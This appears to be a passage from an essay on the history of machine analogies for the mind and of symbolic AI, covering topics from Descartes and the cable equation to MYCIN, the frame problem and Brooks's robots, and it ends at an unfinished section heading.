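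Chen and his co-authors could reply by citing Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody concluded that he was no longer generally intelligent. But he couldn't hold down an ordinary job or learn his way around a new neighbourhood. If human-level intelligence means what Molaison still had after the operation, his case removes the main objection to the claim that machines have it. But if it means being able to do what a well-educated adult does over months and years, the missing memory is a serious shortcoming, and five minutes of conversation or an afternoon of unfamiliar games will not show whether a system has that ability.

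## Machines as models of the mind and brain

Anyone who asks whether a machine can think has some idea of how people think, and for about four centuries scholars have drawn much of that idea from machines. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (Cobb, 2021) traces one group of these models from the first telegraphs to present-day maps of neural connections. It starts with the older belief, held in the West for millennia, that a fluid or spirit in the nerves produced movement.

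### Fluids, clockwork and wires

In the 1630s René Descartes suggested that nerves work like the plumbing of the moving statues he had seen in Parisian parks. In his model, heat on the foot pulls a thread inside the nerve, the thread opens a pore in the brain, and a fluid runs down to the leg muscle and inflates it. This explained how a leg can pull back from a fire before the person decides to move it. But people who cut nerves open found no such fluid, and when Jan Swammerdam sealed a frog's muscle in a tube, it didn't swell as it contracted. These findings refuted the hydraulic model, though physiologists kept the idea of a reflex that runs from a sense organ to a muscle without any decision.

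The clockwork model was vaguer. Thomas Hobbes thought that thinking arose from small motions in the brain, and people still speak of "impressions" as if experience left a dent. Cobb concludes that there was no evidence for such ideas, but they did encourage a useful method. In *Peak Brain*, Cowles (2020) quotes the anatomist Nicolaus Steno, who argued in the seventeenth century that since the brain is a machine, one should take it apart and study what the pieces do. Gottfried Leibniz saw a limit to this method. He argued that someone who could walk around inside a thinking machine, as one walks around a mill, would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception.

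Inventors developed the electric telegraph in the late 1830s, and writers soon compared nerves with its wires, since both seemed to carry messages almost instantly. Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1850 that nerves are much slower, timing the signal in a frog's nerve at roughly 30 metres a second. He still used the comparison to answer his teacher Johannes Müller, who believed that the nerves of each sense have an energy of their own. Helmholtz replied in 1863 that identical telegraph wires can ring a bell or explode a mine, depending on the apparatus at the end. He concluded that all nerves carry the same kind of signal and that the brain interprets it in different ways. Neuroscientists still accept most of this conclusion.

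The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal compared a single nerve cell to a telegraph, with separate parts to receive, transmit and distribute currents. But in 1894 he rejected the telegraph as a model of the whole brain, because mental exercise seems to change the brain and a fixed grid of wires cannot grow new lines.

The telephone exchange removed part of this objection, because an operator can connect a caller to many different lines. The philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain a central exchange that lets messages through or delays them. However, a switchboard lacks even simple feedback loops, and it doesn't change the messages it carries. Neuroscientists kept the useful part of the model, the wiring diagram, and in 1986 a team published a complete one for a tiny worm. Such diagrams have turned out to be insufficient to explain how a nervous system works. A circuit of some 30 neurons in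 the lobster's stomach can produce radically different behaviours, and very different circuits can produce the same one. Human brains keep the same physical connections under anaesthesia, even though they plainly work differently.

### The cable equation

The telegraph also gave neuroscience some mathematics. In the 1850s engineers wanted to know why signals sent through long undersea cables arrived late and blurred. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated the cable as a conducting core inside an insulator, with seawater as a second conductor outside. His equation was

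∂²V/∂x² = RC ∂V/∂t

where V is the voltage at distance x and time t, and R and C are the resistance and the capacity to store charge of each unit of length. It follows that the delay grows with the square of the distance, so a signal takes four times as long to get through a cable twice as long.

A nerve fibre has the same layout, with salty fluid inside, a thin membrane, and salty fluid outside. The membrane leaks, however, so physiologists added a term for the leak:

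λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here λ determines how far a voltage spreads, and τ how quickly it changes. If an experimenter holds one end of a long fibre at a steady extra voltage V₀, the extra voltage at a distance x from that end settles at V₀e^(−x/λ), so it falls by about 63 per cent over each distance λ. In the giant nerve fibre of the squid, λ is roughly half a centimetre. Less than one twenty-thousandth of the extra voltage would remain after five centimetres, so a nerve that was only a cable could not carry a message across the animal's body.

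In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley replaced the simple leak with sodium and potassium currents, based on their measurements of how readily the squid's membrane lets each through at different voltages. In their model, the voltage that spreads from one patch of membrane opens the next patch to sodium, and the sodium flowing in restores the pulse to its full size. They calculated that the pulse should travel at 18.8 metres a second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

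Hodgkin and Huxley thus kept Thomson's account of how voltage spreads and dropped the idea of a passive wire. The mathematics had never been specific to telegraphs. Thomson took the form of his equation from Joseph Fourier's theory of how heat flows along a bar. An equation holds for anything that meets its conditions, so when one borrowed from a machine fits the brain, that is little evidence that the brain resembles the machine in other ways.

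### Behaviourism and its partial return

Many American psychologists of the early twentieth century had little use for models of what happens inside the head. The dominant school was behaviourism, and its most radical version, B. F. Skinner's, treated the mind as a black box. Gerd Gigerenzer's *How to Explain Behavior?* (2020) writes the laws Skinner sought as b = f(s), where b is the behaviour and s is the pattern of stimuli. Behaviourists wanted, reasonably, to admit only what others could observe, and they found real regularities. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the clicks of a metronome that had accompanied food. Skinner found that animals learn a behaviour faster when it is rewarded every time, but continue it longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded only some of the time.

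John Garcia and Robert Koelling found in 1966 that rats learned in a single trial to avoid flavoured water followed by nausea, but had great difficulty learning to avoid the same taste when an electric shock followed it. On the simplest version of these laws, it should hardly matter which stimulus goes with which outcome. Gigerenzer suspects that Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language did even more damage. Chomsky argued that rewards cannot explain how a child learns a language and that some of the ability must be innate.

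Behaviourism had failed as a complete account, but the laws of conditioning survived in a restricted form. Psychologists turned to information processing, the view that a person takes in, stores and transforms information in a series of steps. This made it acceptable for them to talk about memory and attention again.

Reward then came back in a mathematical form. In experiments by Leon Kamin in the late 1960s, rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned almost nothing about a light that was later added to the noise, even though the light now came before every shock. Pairing two things was evidently not enough, and the outcome also had to be a surprise. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea. One common method computes an error

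δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total future reward expected from the situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the system raises its estimate V(s). In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like δ. The cells fire at unexpected juice, and after training they fire at the signal that predicts the juice instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, they fall quiet.

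Reinforcement learning revived the behaviourists' emphasis on reward but not their ban on explaining behaviour by internal states. Its value function, V(s), is an expectation of future reward, which is the kind of internal state Skinner wanted to do without.

### Theories made from tools

Once psychologists could discuss mental processes again, they needed concepts to describe them. Gigerenzer argues in *From Tools to Theories* (1991) that they took many of these concepts from their own research tools. He claims that scientists who use a tool every day begin to see their subject in terms of it, and that their colleagues accept the resulting theory more readily if they also use the tool.

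His best example is the detection of faint sounds. Since the early nineteenth century, psychologists had explained this by a threshold, a level of stimulation below which a person hears nothing. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed instead that the mind works like a statistician testing one hypothesis against another. It compares how probable the sensory evidence x would be if there were a signal with how probable it would be if there were only noise, and reports a signal when

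p(x | signal) / p(x | noise) > β

The threshold β depends on how bad each kind of error is. If signals occur half the time and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best value for β is 1/3, so the listener should report a signal even when noise is somewhat more likely. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had devised the same formula for statistical tests. The theory also required a new kind of data, because experimenters now had to count false alarms and misses separately. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with a lot of existing data, and criticised the form of those data.

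The second example is Harold Kelley's attribution theory of 1967, which proposed that ordinary people find causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a technique that psychologists use to tell which of several factors makes a difference. By then, about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology used it. Suppose Mary laughs at a comedian. If everybody laughs at him and Mary seldom laughs at other comedians, an observer attributes her laughter to the comedian. If nobody else laughs at him but Mary laughs at every comedian, the observer attributes it to Mary.

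Gigerenzer's main evidence is the timing. Inferential statistics became standard in American experimental psychology between 1940 and 1955, and there were almost no theories of the mind as a statistician before then. The mathematics alone cannot explain the timing, since astronomers had used similar tests in the early nineteenth century. But they trusted the theory and used the tests to reject suspect observations. Gigerenzer points out that if Kelley had lived then, he would probably have described a mind that tests its data against its expectations, rather than the reverse.

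The computer took longer to gain acceptance as a model of the mind. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Herbert Simon learned to program an IBM machine in the summer of 1954 and then, that same summer, began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of programs, or of statements about programs. But even at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to the new approach, nobody had simulated a mental process by 1969. In 1965–66 the center's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which were spent on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think that wide acceptance came only when psychologists got personal computers in the late 1970s.

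Simon responded in letters to an earlier version of this history. He said "right on" to its general argument and found the explanation of the delay convincing, but he had two objections. He argued that the computer could not be the sole cause, because only people who were already wondering how humans process information could have seen it in this way. He also refused to call his view a metaphor, because he regarded a program that simulates thought as a psychological theory, with the same standing as a set of equations in physics.

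The timing is good evidence for the first part of the claim but weaker evidence for the second. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at Carnegie Mellon, his own university, had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but the Apple II only went on sale in 1977, so some of the growth must have come before personal computers. Behaviourism was also losing support for other reasons in those years, so it is hard to say how much the tools contributed. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, also acknowledge that many tools never became theories, including the weights used in early experiments on touch and, more recently, brain scanners. We therefore cannot use the account to predict which tools will become theories.

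A theory's origin also does not settle whether it is true. Signal detection theory is useful because it separates how well someone hears from how willing she is to say that she heard something. But knowing the origin helps in finding assumptions that came from the tool. Simon wrote that because computers carry out one step after another, it was natural to suppose that people do too, and he built a model of memory on that basis. Whether people work this way is an empirical question, but Simon took his answer from the computer before anyone ran an experiment. Gigerenzer and Sturm add that a new tool may produce the only data used to test the theory it inspired, which makes the test partly circular.

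### Whether the brain is a computer

The popular argument against the computer model starts from earlier machines that people compared to the brain. In *The Empty Brain* (2016), the psychologist Robert Epstein lists hydraulics, clockwork, electricity and the telegraph, and concludes that people will give up the computer comparison too. John Daugman had warned fellow brain scientists about the same pattern in 1990. John Searle, in a passage that the IT History Society reproduces, recalls that in his childhood everyone assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard ("What else could it be?"). *Freud compared the brain to a steam engine* (Pasanek, 2015) reports that even Gary Marcus, who defends the computer view, concedes that science has a "poor track record" with such comparisons.

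People have generally compared the brain with the latest technology, though the list of examples is selective. Theories of the brain have also influenced the design of machines. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logical switches, and John von Neumann drew on their work when he designed an early computer. McCulloch and Pitts were wrong about neurons, so the computer resembled a mistaken theory of the brain.

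The premise that the earlier models failed is much less accurate. The hydraulic model did fail, but the mathematics of cables and Helmholtz's conclusion about nerve signals are still in use. Cobb sees no sign that neuroscientists are about to abandon wiring diagrams. If the computer model is superseded as the telegraph model was, we should expect much of it to survive.

The argument also assumes that a computer is a kind of machine, as a telegraph is. Richards and Lillicrap (2022) deny this in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*. In computer science, an algorithm is a finite recipe that one can follow mechanically. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined this idea exactly in 1936, and their definitions proved equivalent. Richards and Lillicrap say that computer scientists call something a computer if it could carry out any algorithm given enough time, memory and energy. A thrown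 ball doesn't qualify, because it can only trace its own path. The definition doesn't require silicon or electricity, so it includes the clerks who did sums for a living and whose job title was "computer".

If a computer is anything that can in theory compute whatever is computable, brains arguably qualify. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, and real neural circuits can presumably do at least as much as artificial neural networks, which in theory meet that definition. If "computer" instead means a device like a laptop, which mostly works through instructions in order and keeps data in a separate memory, brains are clearly not computers, because they do a huge number of things at once and constantly act on the world that supplies their input.

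Romain Brette (2022) replied in *Brains as Computers*, which defines a computer as something programmable. He thinks the phrase "in theory" hides this requirement. One could in theory assemble a large pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer. It would need machinery that builds the right circuit when given instructions. Similarly, somebody could perhaps rewire a cat's brain to play chess, but the cat cannot do the rewiring itself, and neither evolution nor learning is literally a programmer.

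This is a good objection to the argument from neural networks. It doesn't apply to the argument from pencil and paper, and Brette accepts that an educated person who follows written instructions is "trivially" a computer. But we can infer very little from that about the rest of what brains do. Without further evidence, nobody would conclude that a woman catches a ball by the method she uses for long division.

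Brette also argues that not everything that obeys laws is following an algorithm. Astronomers can calculate the motion of the planets step by step, but the planets don't move by carrying out those calculations. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are likewise laws relating physical quantities, even though a computer can simulate them. He also cites Watt's governor, which regulates an engine without performing any sequence of operations. Finally, he argues that comparing the mind to a computer is circular. Engineers borrowed mental terms such as "memory" to describe computers, so it isn't surprising that computer terms fit the mind so well.

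Both points are fair, but brains can still compute in a more modest sense. For Brette, "compute" means more than "transform" only if the output represents something and so can be correct or incorrect. The fruit fly's compass seems to meet this condition. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman described a ring of cells in the fly's brain with a patch of activity that moves round as the fly turns. In the dark the patch keeps tracking the turns but gradually drifts away from the fly's true direction. It is natural to call this drift an error about the direction, although the circuit may well be closer to a governor than to a program. Halassa argues similarly in *Is the Brain a Computer?* He rejects the architecture of a digital computer but holds that neurons and circuits almost certainly carry out identifiable transformations that represent things in the world.

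I think the popular argument is right about the laptop model of the brain but wrong about the mathematical notion of computation. The laptop model, which treats thoughts as software, is already superseded, and Richards and Lillicrap reject it as firmly as Epstein does. The mathematical notion is likely to last, as the cable equation did, because it never described one particular machine. But it is also safer because it is a weaker claim about the brain. Cowan and Sharp, in *Neural Nets*, call the brain a "biological computer" and say a few sentences later that there is no theory of the brain.

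The notion becomes useful when researchers specify which computation they mean. Richards and Lillicrap's examples include ideas from reinforcement learning that help explain why resting animals replay their memories. An abstract on World Wide, a site for online seminars, suggests that computing is valuable because it helps researchers model the brain's processes, whether or not the brain is a computer. This is probably the best way to move past the dispute, since a model can be wrong in its details in a way that a category can't.

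### Comparing language models with brain activity

Language models have since made it possible to compare a particular program with a particular brain. Researchers record a participant's brain activity, using a scanner or electrodes on the brain, while the participant reads or hears a passage. They then run the same passage through a language model and take the numbers its units produce. They use part of the recordings to fit a formula that predicts the brain activity as a weighted sum of those numbers, and they test it on the rest. They usually report the result as a fraction of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings.

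Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way in 2021. The best came close to the maximum on one set of brain scans, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the brain better. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported that, in patients listening to a podcast, electrodes picked up information about a word before the patients heard it. These findings suggest, but do not prove, that the brain understands language by predicting words, as a language model does.

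The match between language models and the brain doesn't establish that the brain also works by predicting the next word. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that the layers of a language model that were best at predicting the next word were not the ones that best matched brain activity. They suggest that a model trained on prediction picks up many features of language, and that the brain responds to those features for other reasons. Schrimpf's team had also found that some models matched brain activity fairly well before any training, which is hard to explain if the match comes from learning to predict.

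Some of the high scores may not even reflect language. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three widely used sets of brain recordings. Brain activity changes slowly, and when test items are chosen at random, many fall right next to items used to fit the formula. With test items chosen this way, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the activity better than the language models did. When the researchers kept neighbouring items together, sentence length and position in the passage explained an untrained model's scores on one of the sets.

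A more demanding test is to use a model to change brain activity. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to pick sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas, and the sentences had the intended effect on new participants. A statistical accident of the original recordings cannot explain this result, which shows that the model captures something about which sentences strongly activate those areas. But weighted sums of a model's units cannot explain how the cells produce these responses. Hodgkin and Huxley could make a stronger claim about the squid's nerve because they had measured the sodium and potassium currents separately, and each term in their equations stood for something in the membrane.

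## Intelligence as symbol manipulation

Herbert Simon refused to call his view of the mind a metaphor because he thought evidence could confirm or refute it. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Simon named that view the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means ..." Most work in symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, rested on something like this claim.

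A symbol in their sense is a physical pattern, such as a pattern of charges in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if it lets the system affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, and the system must be able to carry those out. An ordinary computer running a suitable programming language meets these conditions.

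"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon took human action as the standard for "general", so the system has to behave in a way that suits its ends in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

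A single generally intelligent system that worked without symbols would refute the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for general intelligence. The claim that it is sufficient is much harder to refute, because people who fail to build an intelligent program may just have organised it badly.

To support the claim that symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence, Newell and Simon pointed to twenty years of programs that played games, scheduled work and solved puzzles. To support the claim that it is necessary, they relied on psychologists who had modelled human problem solving and memory as symbol manipulation. They added that nobody had a specific rival theory. Behaviourists, and the Gestalt psychologists who studied how people grasp whole patterns, had never shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task. This was a fair point in 1976, but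 it would stop supporting their claim once a rival theory appeared.

### Search and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was that such a system uses its symbols to search for solutions. In their account, stating a problem requires a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Chess has an easy test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player with limited time has to try promising moves first. A rule of thumb for choosing which to try is called a heuristic. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* illustrates the idea with a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination is certain to open it, while listening for the tumblers to drop may fail but is usually much faster.

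The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1957, used a heuristic called means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, and looks in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation doesn't fit the current situation, GPS adds a subgoal of making it fit. Here it turns the logical expression "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

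| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not-P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | "A and B" becomes "B and A" |
| (if not-P then Q) and R | There is an "if–then" where the goal has "or" | "if A then B" becomes "not-A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" becomes "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

In the second step, A is "not-P", so "not-A" is P. GPS never tries rules at random, and it would use the same procedure on a different kind of puzzle if given a different table.

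Many of GPS's mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud while they solved problems, so Newell and Simon could also offer it as a theory of human thought. But people had already done part of the problem-solving by choosing the notation, the permitted rules and the table of differences. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a short guide to the theory, says that GPS could be applied only to well-defined problems. In 1976, Newell and Simon conceded that the question of how a system devises its own representation of a new problem was still "very much on the frontier" of research.

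### MYCIN's rules and its examination

GPS had a general method and very little knowledge. From the mid-1960s a group at Stanford University tried the reverse with DENDRAL, a program that used a great deal of specialised chemistry to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. Its success led to MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections. MYCIN kept its medical knowledge in if–then rules, separate from the program that applied them.

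Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives some of these rules in English. Rule 37 applies when the organism in a sample has not been identified with certainty. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a certain purple dye), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

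MYCIN usually worked backwards from what it needed to know:

1. The goal rule, number 92, recommends drugs if some organism requires treatment, so MYCIN looks for rules that could establish this.
2. By rule 90, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
3. By rule 38, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
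4. No rule can establish where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

MYCIN then uses the answers to work back up the chain. Suppose the doctor is sure about the dye and air conditions in rule 37 but enters the rod shape with a certainty of 7 out of 10. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the conditions, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty of 0.8 to get 0.56. If another rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, MYCIN removes half of the remaining doubt, which gives 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78. The doctor can type WHY to see the reasoning that led to a question.

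In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

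| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

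MYCIN ranked first, but it received only 52 favourable ratings to the best specialist's 50, so the result is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. The evaluation used ten cases, which Yu and colleagues acknowledged was a small number.

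The test of MYCIN was hard and fair, and it is good evidence that a few hundred rules can match specialists at a task that takes them years to learn. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Its high score on written cases could not show whether doctors would accept it or how it would affect their patients.

### From puzzles to kitchens

Before MYCIN started, a doctor had examined each of those patients, decided what was worth recording and written it down. Similarly, GPS began from a formula. Newell and Simon noted that AI researchers had taken up the easy, well-structured tasks first, and by 1976 they could list projects on vision, speech and hand-eye coordination. They thought modest funding and the labour of building large systems were mainly what had limited progress so far, and they saw no sign yet of a limit to the hypothesis.

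However, the new tasks differed in kind. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could converse in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table and move them on request. According to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, such systems worked only in very limited domains with a restricted vocabulary. SHRDLU's world contained only what Winograd had put there. A robot in a real kitchen would have to find objects in a camera image, account for tea spilling, and cope with people moving things while it works.

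The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Perception turned out to be most of the difficulty, though researchers in symbolic AI had treated it as a preliminary step that would supply the symbols.

### The frame problem

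Reasoning about change proved difficult even when people supplied all the symbols. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed that a program should decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. While working this out, they encountered and named the frame problem.

Suppose a robot's program contains the facts that a cup is on the kitchen table, that the cup is blue and that the door is open. It also has a rule that when the robot carries a thing somewhere, the thing is then in that place. After the robot carries the cup to the hall, the program can prove that the cup is there, but not that it is still blue or that the door is still open. Those facts described the situation before the robot moved, and the program has no rule for concluding that they still hold. A programmer can add a statement that carrying a thing doesn't change its colour,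 another that carrying a thing doesn't close doors, and so on. With 50 kinds of fact and 10 kinds of action, she may need nearly 500 such statements.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson found a practical way round this in 1971, in a planning program for a mobile robot. For each action they listed the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and the program assumed that everything else stays the same. Carrying the cup deletes "the cup is on the table" and adds "the cup is in the hall", and nobody has to state that the door hasn't moved. But if there is tea in the cup, and the program has separately recorded that the tea is in the kitchen, it will keep that record after the cup moves unless somebody has thought of such side effects in advance.

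Logicians later found a neater solution. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one statement for each kind of fact, covering everything that can change it. For example, a thing is blue after an action if the robot has just painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the robot has not just painted it another colour. This method takes about 50 statements instead of 500. It largely solves the original problem for a world in which someone can list everything that could change each fact.

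Philosophers had meanwhile taken up a broader version of the problem. In a 1984 story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Telling the robot to ignore irrelevant facts doesn't help unless it can tell which facts are irrelevant without examining them all. Reiter's method doesn't help either, because somebody must first choose which facts matter. People solve this problem all the time, so some mechanism can do it, but symbolic AI never produced a general one.

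### What experts can and cannot tell a programmer

The MYCIN project gives an idea of how much effort it would take to write down enough knowledge to deal with tea, bombs and everything else. Edward Shortliffe repeatedly showed a working prototype to his medical colleagues so that they could see what followed from their rules and correct them. The system had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, for one part of one branch of medicine. Some knowledge was hard to express as rules. The team initially wrote the procedure for choosing drugs as ordinary code, so MYCIN could not explain those choices as it explained its diagnoses. Shortliffe also questioned the assumption that the program's 65 clinical variables included everything relevant about a patient.

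Douglas Lenat attempted the same thing for common sense with his project Cyc, which began in 1984. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that Cyc had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules by 2017, an average of about 2,000 new rules a day. The article judges Cyc "nowhere near" general intelligence. It also gives a more mundane reason for the collapse of the expert-systems market in the late 1980s: the programs needed special hardware and could not compete with cheap desktop computers.

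The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that the difficulty was more fundamental than cost. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car without consulting a rule. The Dreyfuses argued that an expert who is asked for rules will repeat the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program built from those rules should therefore perform worse than she does.

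They supported this with a small test. The chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He must have had little attention left to work through lines of play.

Simon had an answer to this kind of evidence. In 1973 he and William Chase had shown players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to rebuild them from memory. A master replaced about sixteen pieces and a beginner about four, but when the pieces were placed at random, the master lost his advantage. Simon concluded that intuition is recognition. In his account, the master has stored tens of thousands of familiar patterns, each linked to a suitable response. These links are much like a very large set of if–then rules that he applies without noticing.

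Both sides can therefore explain Kaplan's performance. MYCIN's score counts against the prediction that rules must fall short of experts, at least when the case is already written down. Simon's reply defends the theory that intelligence is symbol manipulation, but it undermines the method of getting rules by interviewing experts. If experts apply tens of thousands of patterns that they cannot put into words, interviews will not extract them. Dreyfus was right about this, and it mattered more in practice than whether the patterns are symbols.

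Newell was also dissatisfied with the early programs. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), they were too inflexible to become a general theory of mind, and he worked increasingly on this problem, spending his last decade on a system called Soar. When Soar's rules didn't settle what to do next, it treated the deadlock as a new problem, solved it by search, and stored the result as a rule. It could learn some rules this way without an expert, although people still had to give it a representation to start from.

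### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the representation itself was the mistake. Earlier robots such as Shakey, for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote their planner, turned camera images into a central description of the room, used it to make a plan and then carried out the plan. This was slow, and it went wrong if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. From the mid-1980s Brooks built robots out of layers that connect sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles, a second makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. All the layers run at once, and a higher layer can override a lower one, but no part of the robot holds a description of the whole scene.

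A robot named Herbert, after Simon, used this design to collect empty drink cans from desks at MIT. One set of circuits drove it up to a can. The arm began to reach when its own circuits detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. The parts did not send each other messages about cans. Each responded to changes the others had made in the robot's situation, so the robot could adjust at once if a can was no longer there.

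Brooks concluded in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He also argued from evolution that language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and survive in a changing world. Those basic abilities took billions of years to evolve from simple organisms, whereas language and expert knowledge came very late and very quickly.

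The inference about evolution is weak, since something can appear late and quickly and still be complicated. David Kirsh made a better objection the same year. Much of what people do concerns things that are not in front of them, such as next week's journey or a proof, and the world cannot serve as its own model of what is absent. Brooks's own company later faced a mild form of this problem. Its first Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 and covered the floor mostly by reacting to walls and bumps. In 2015 the company added a Roomba that uses a camera to build a map, partly so that it can recharge and then resume where it stopped.

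Simon and Alonso Vera argued in 1993 that Brooks's robots were symbol systems after all, because patterns inside them stand for things outside, such as an obstacle on the left. This saves the hypothesis by making it much weaker. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau replied that if any signal counts as a symbol, then sufficiency is "a given" for anyone who isn't a dualist or some kind of mystic (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*). The hypothesis then means only that a digital machine could be intelligent. In 1976 Newell and Simon had insisted that they were making a more specific claim about how an intelligent system is built.

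### Measuring the move to data

While these arguments went on, many researchers started doing something else. Cristianini (2014) looked for the change in the contents of the longest-running conference series in AI, using Kuhn's idea that a community learns its standards from exemplars. In AI the exemplars are success stories, which show newcomers what a good question and a good answer look like. When the standard success stories are about programs that learn from data instead of programs that reason from rules, goals and expectations change too, often without anyone stating the new assumptions. Published papers preserve a dated record of this change, so one can study it without relying on researchers' memories.

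MIT Technology Review used a cruder method on a larger collection. Its journalists downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the AI section of an online archive up to November 2018 and tracked which words appeared each year. They found that researchers had left knowledge-based systems for machine learning before neural networks became dominant. For some years neural networks were only one of several methods, alongside Bayesian networks, support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms.

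The archive's record starts in 1993, after the market for expert systems had crashed, so a conference series that began earlier would better show the start of the decline. Word counts also can't show why researchers moved away from an idea, because the counts fall in the same way whether it was refuted or went out of fashion. And a method can stay in use after it disappears from abstracts, if everyone takes it for granted.

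Cristianini's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (AIhub, 2020) later described data-driven methods as shortcuts that brought hidden assumptions with them. A method that is harmless in one field may cause trouble in another. Unwritten assumptions are also harder to challenge than rule 37, which a doctor could read and object to.

### What became of each part

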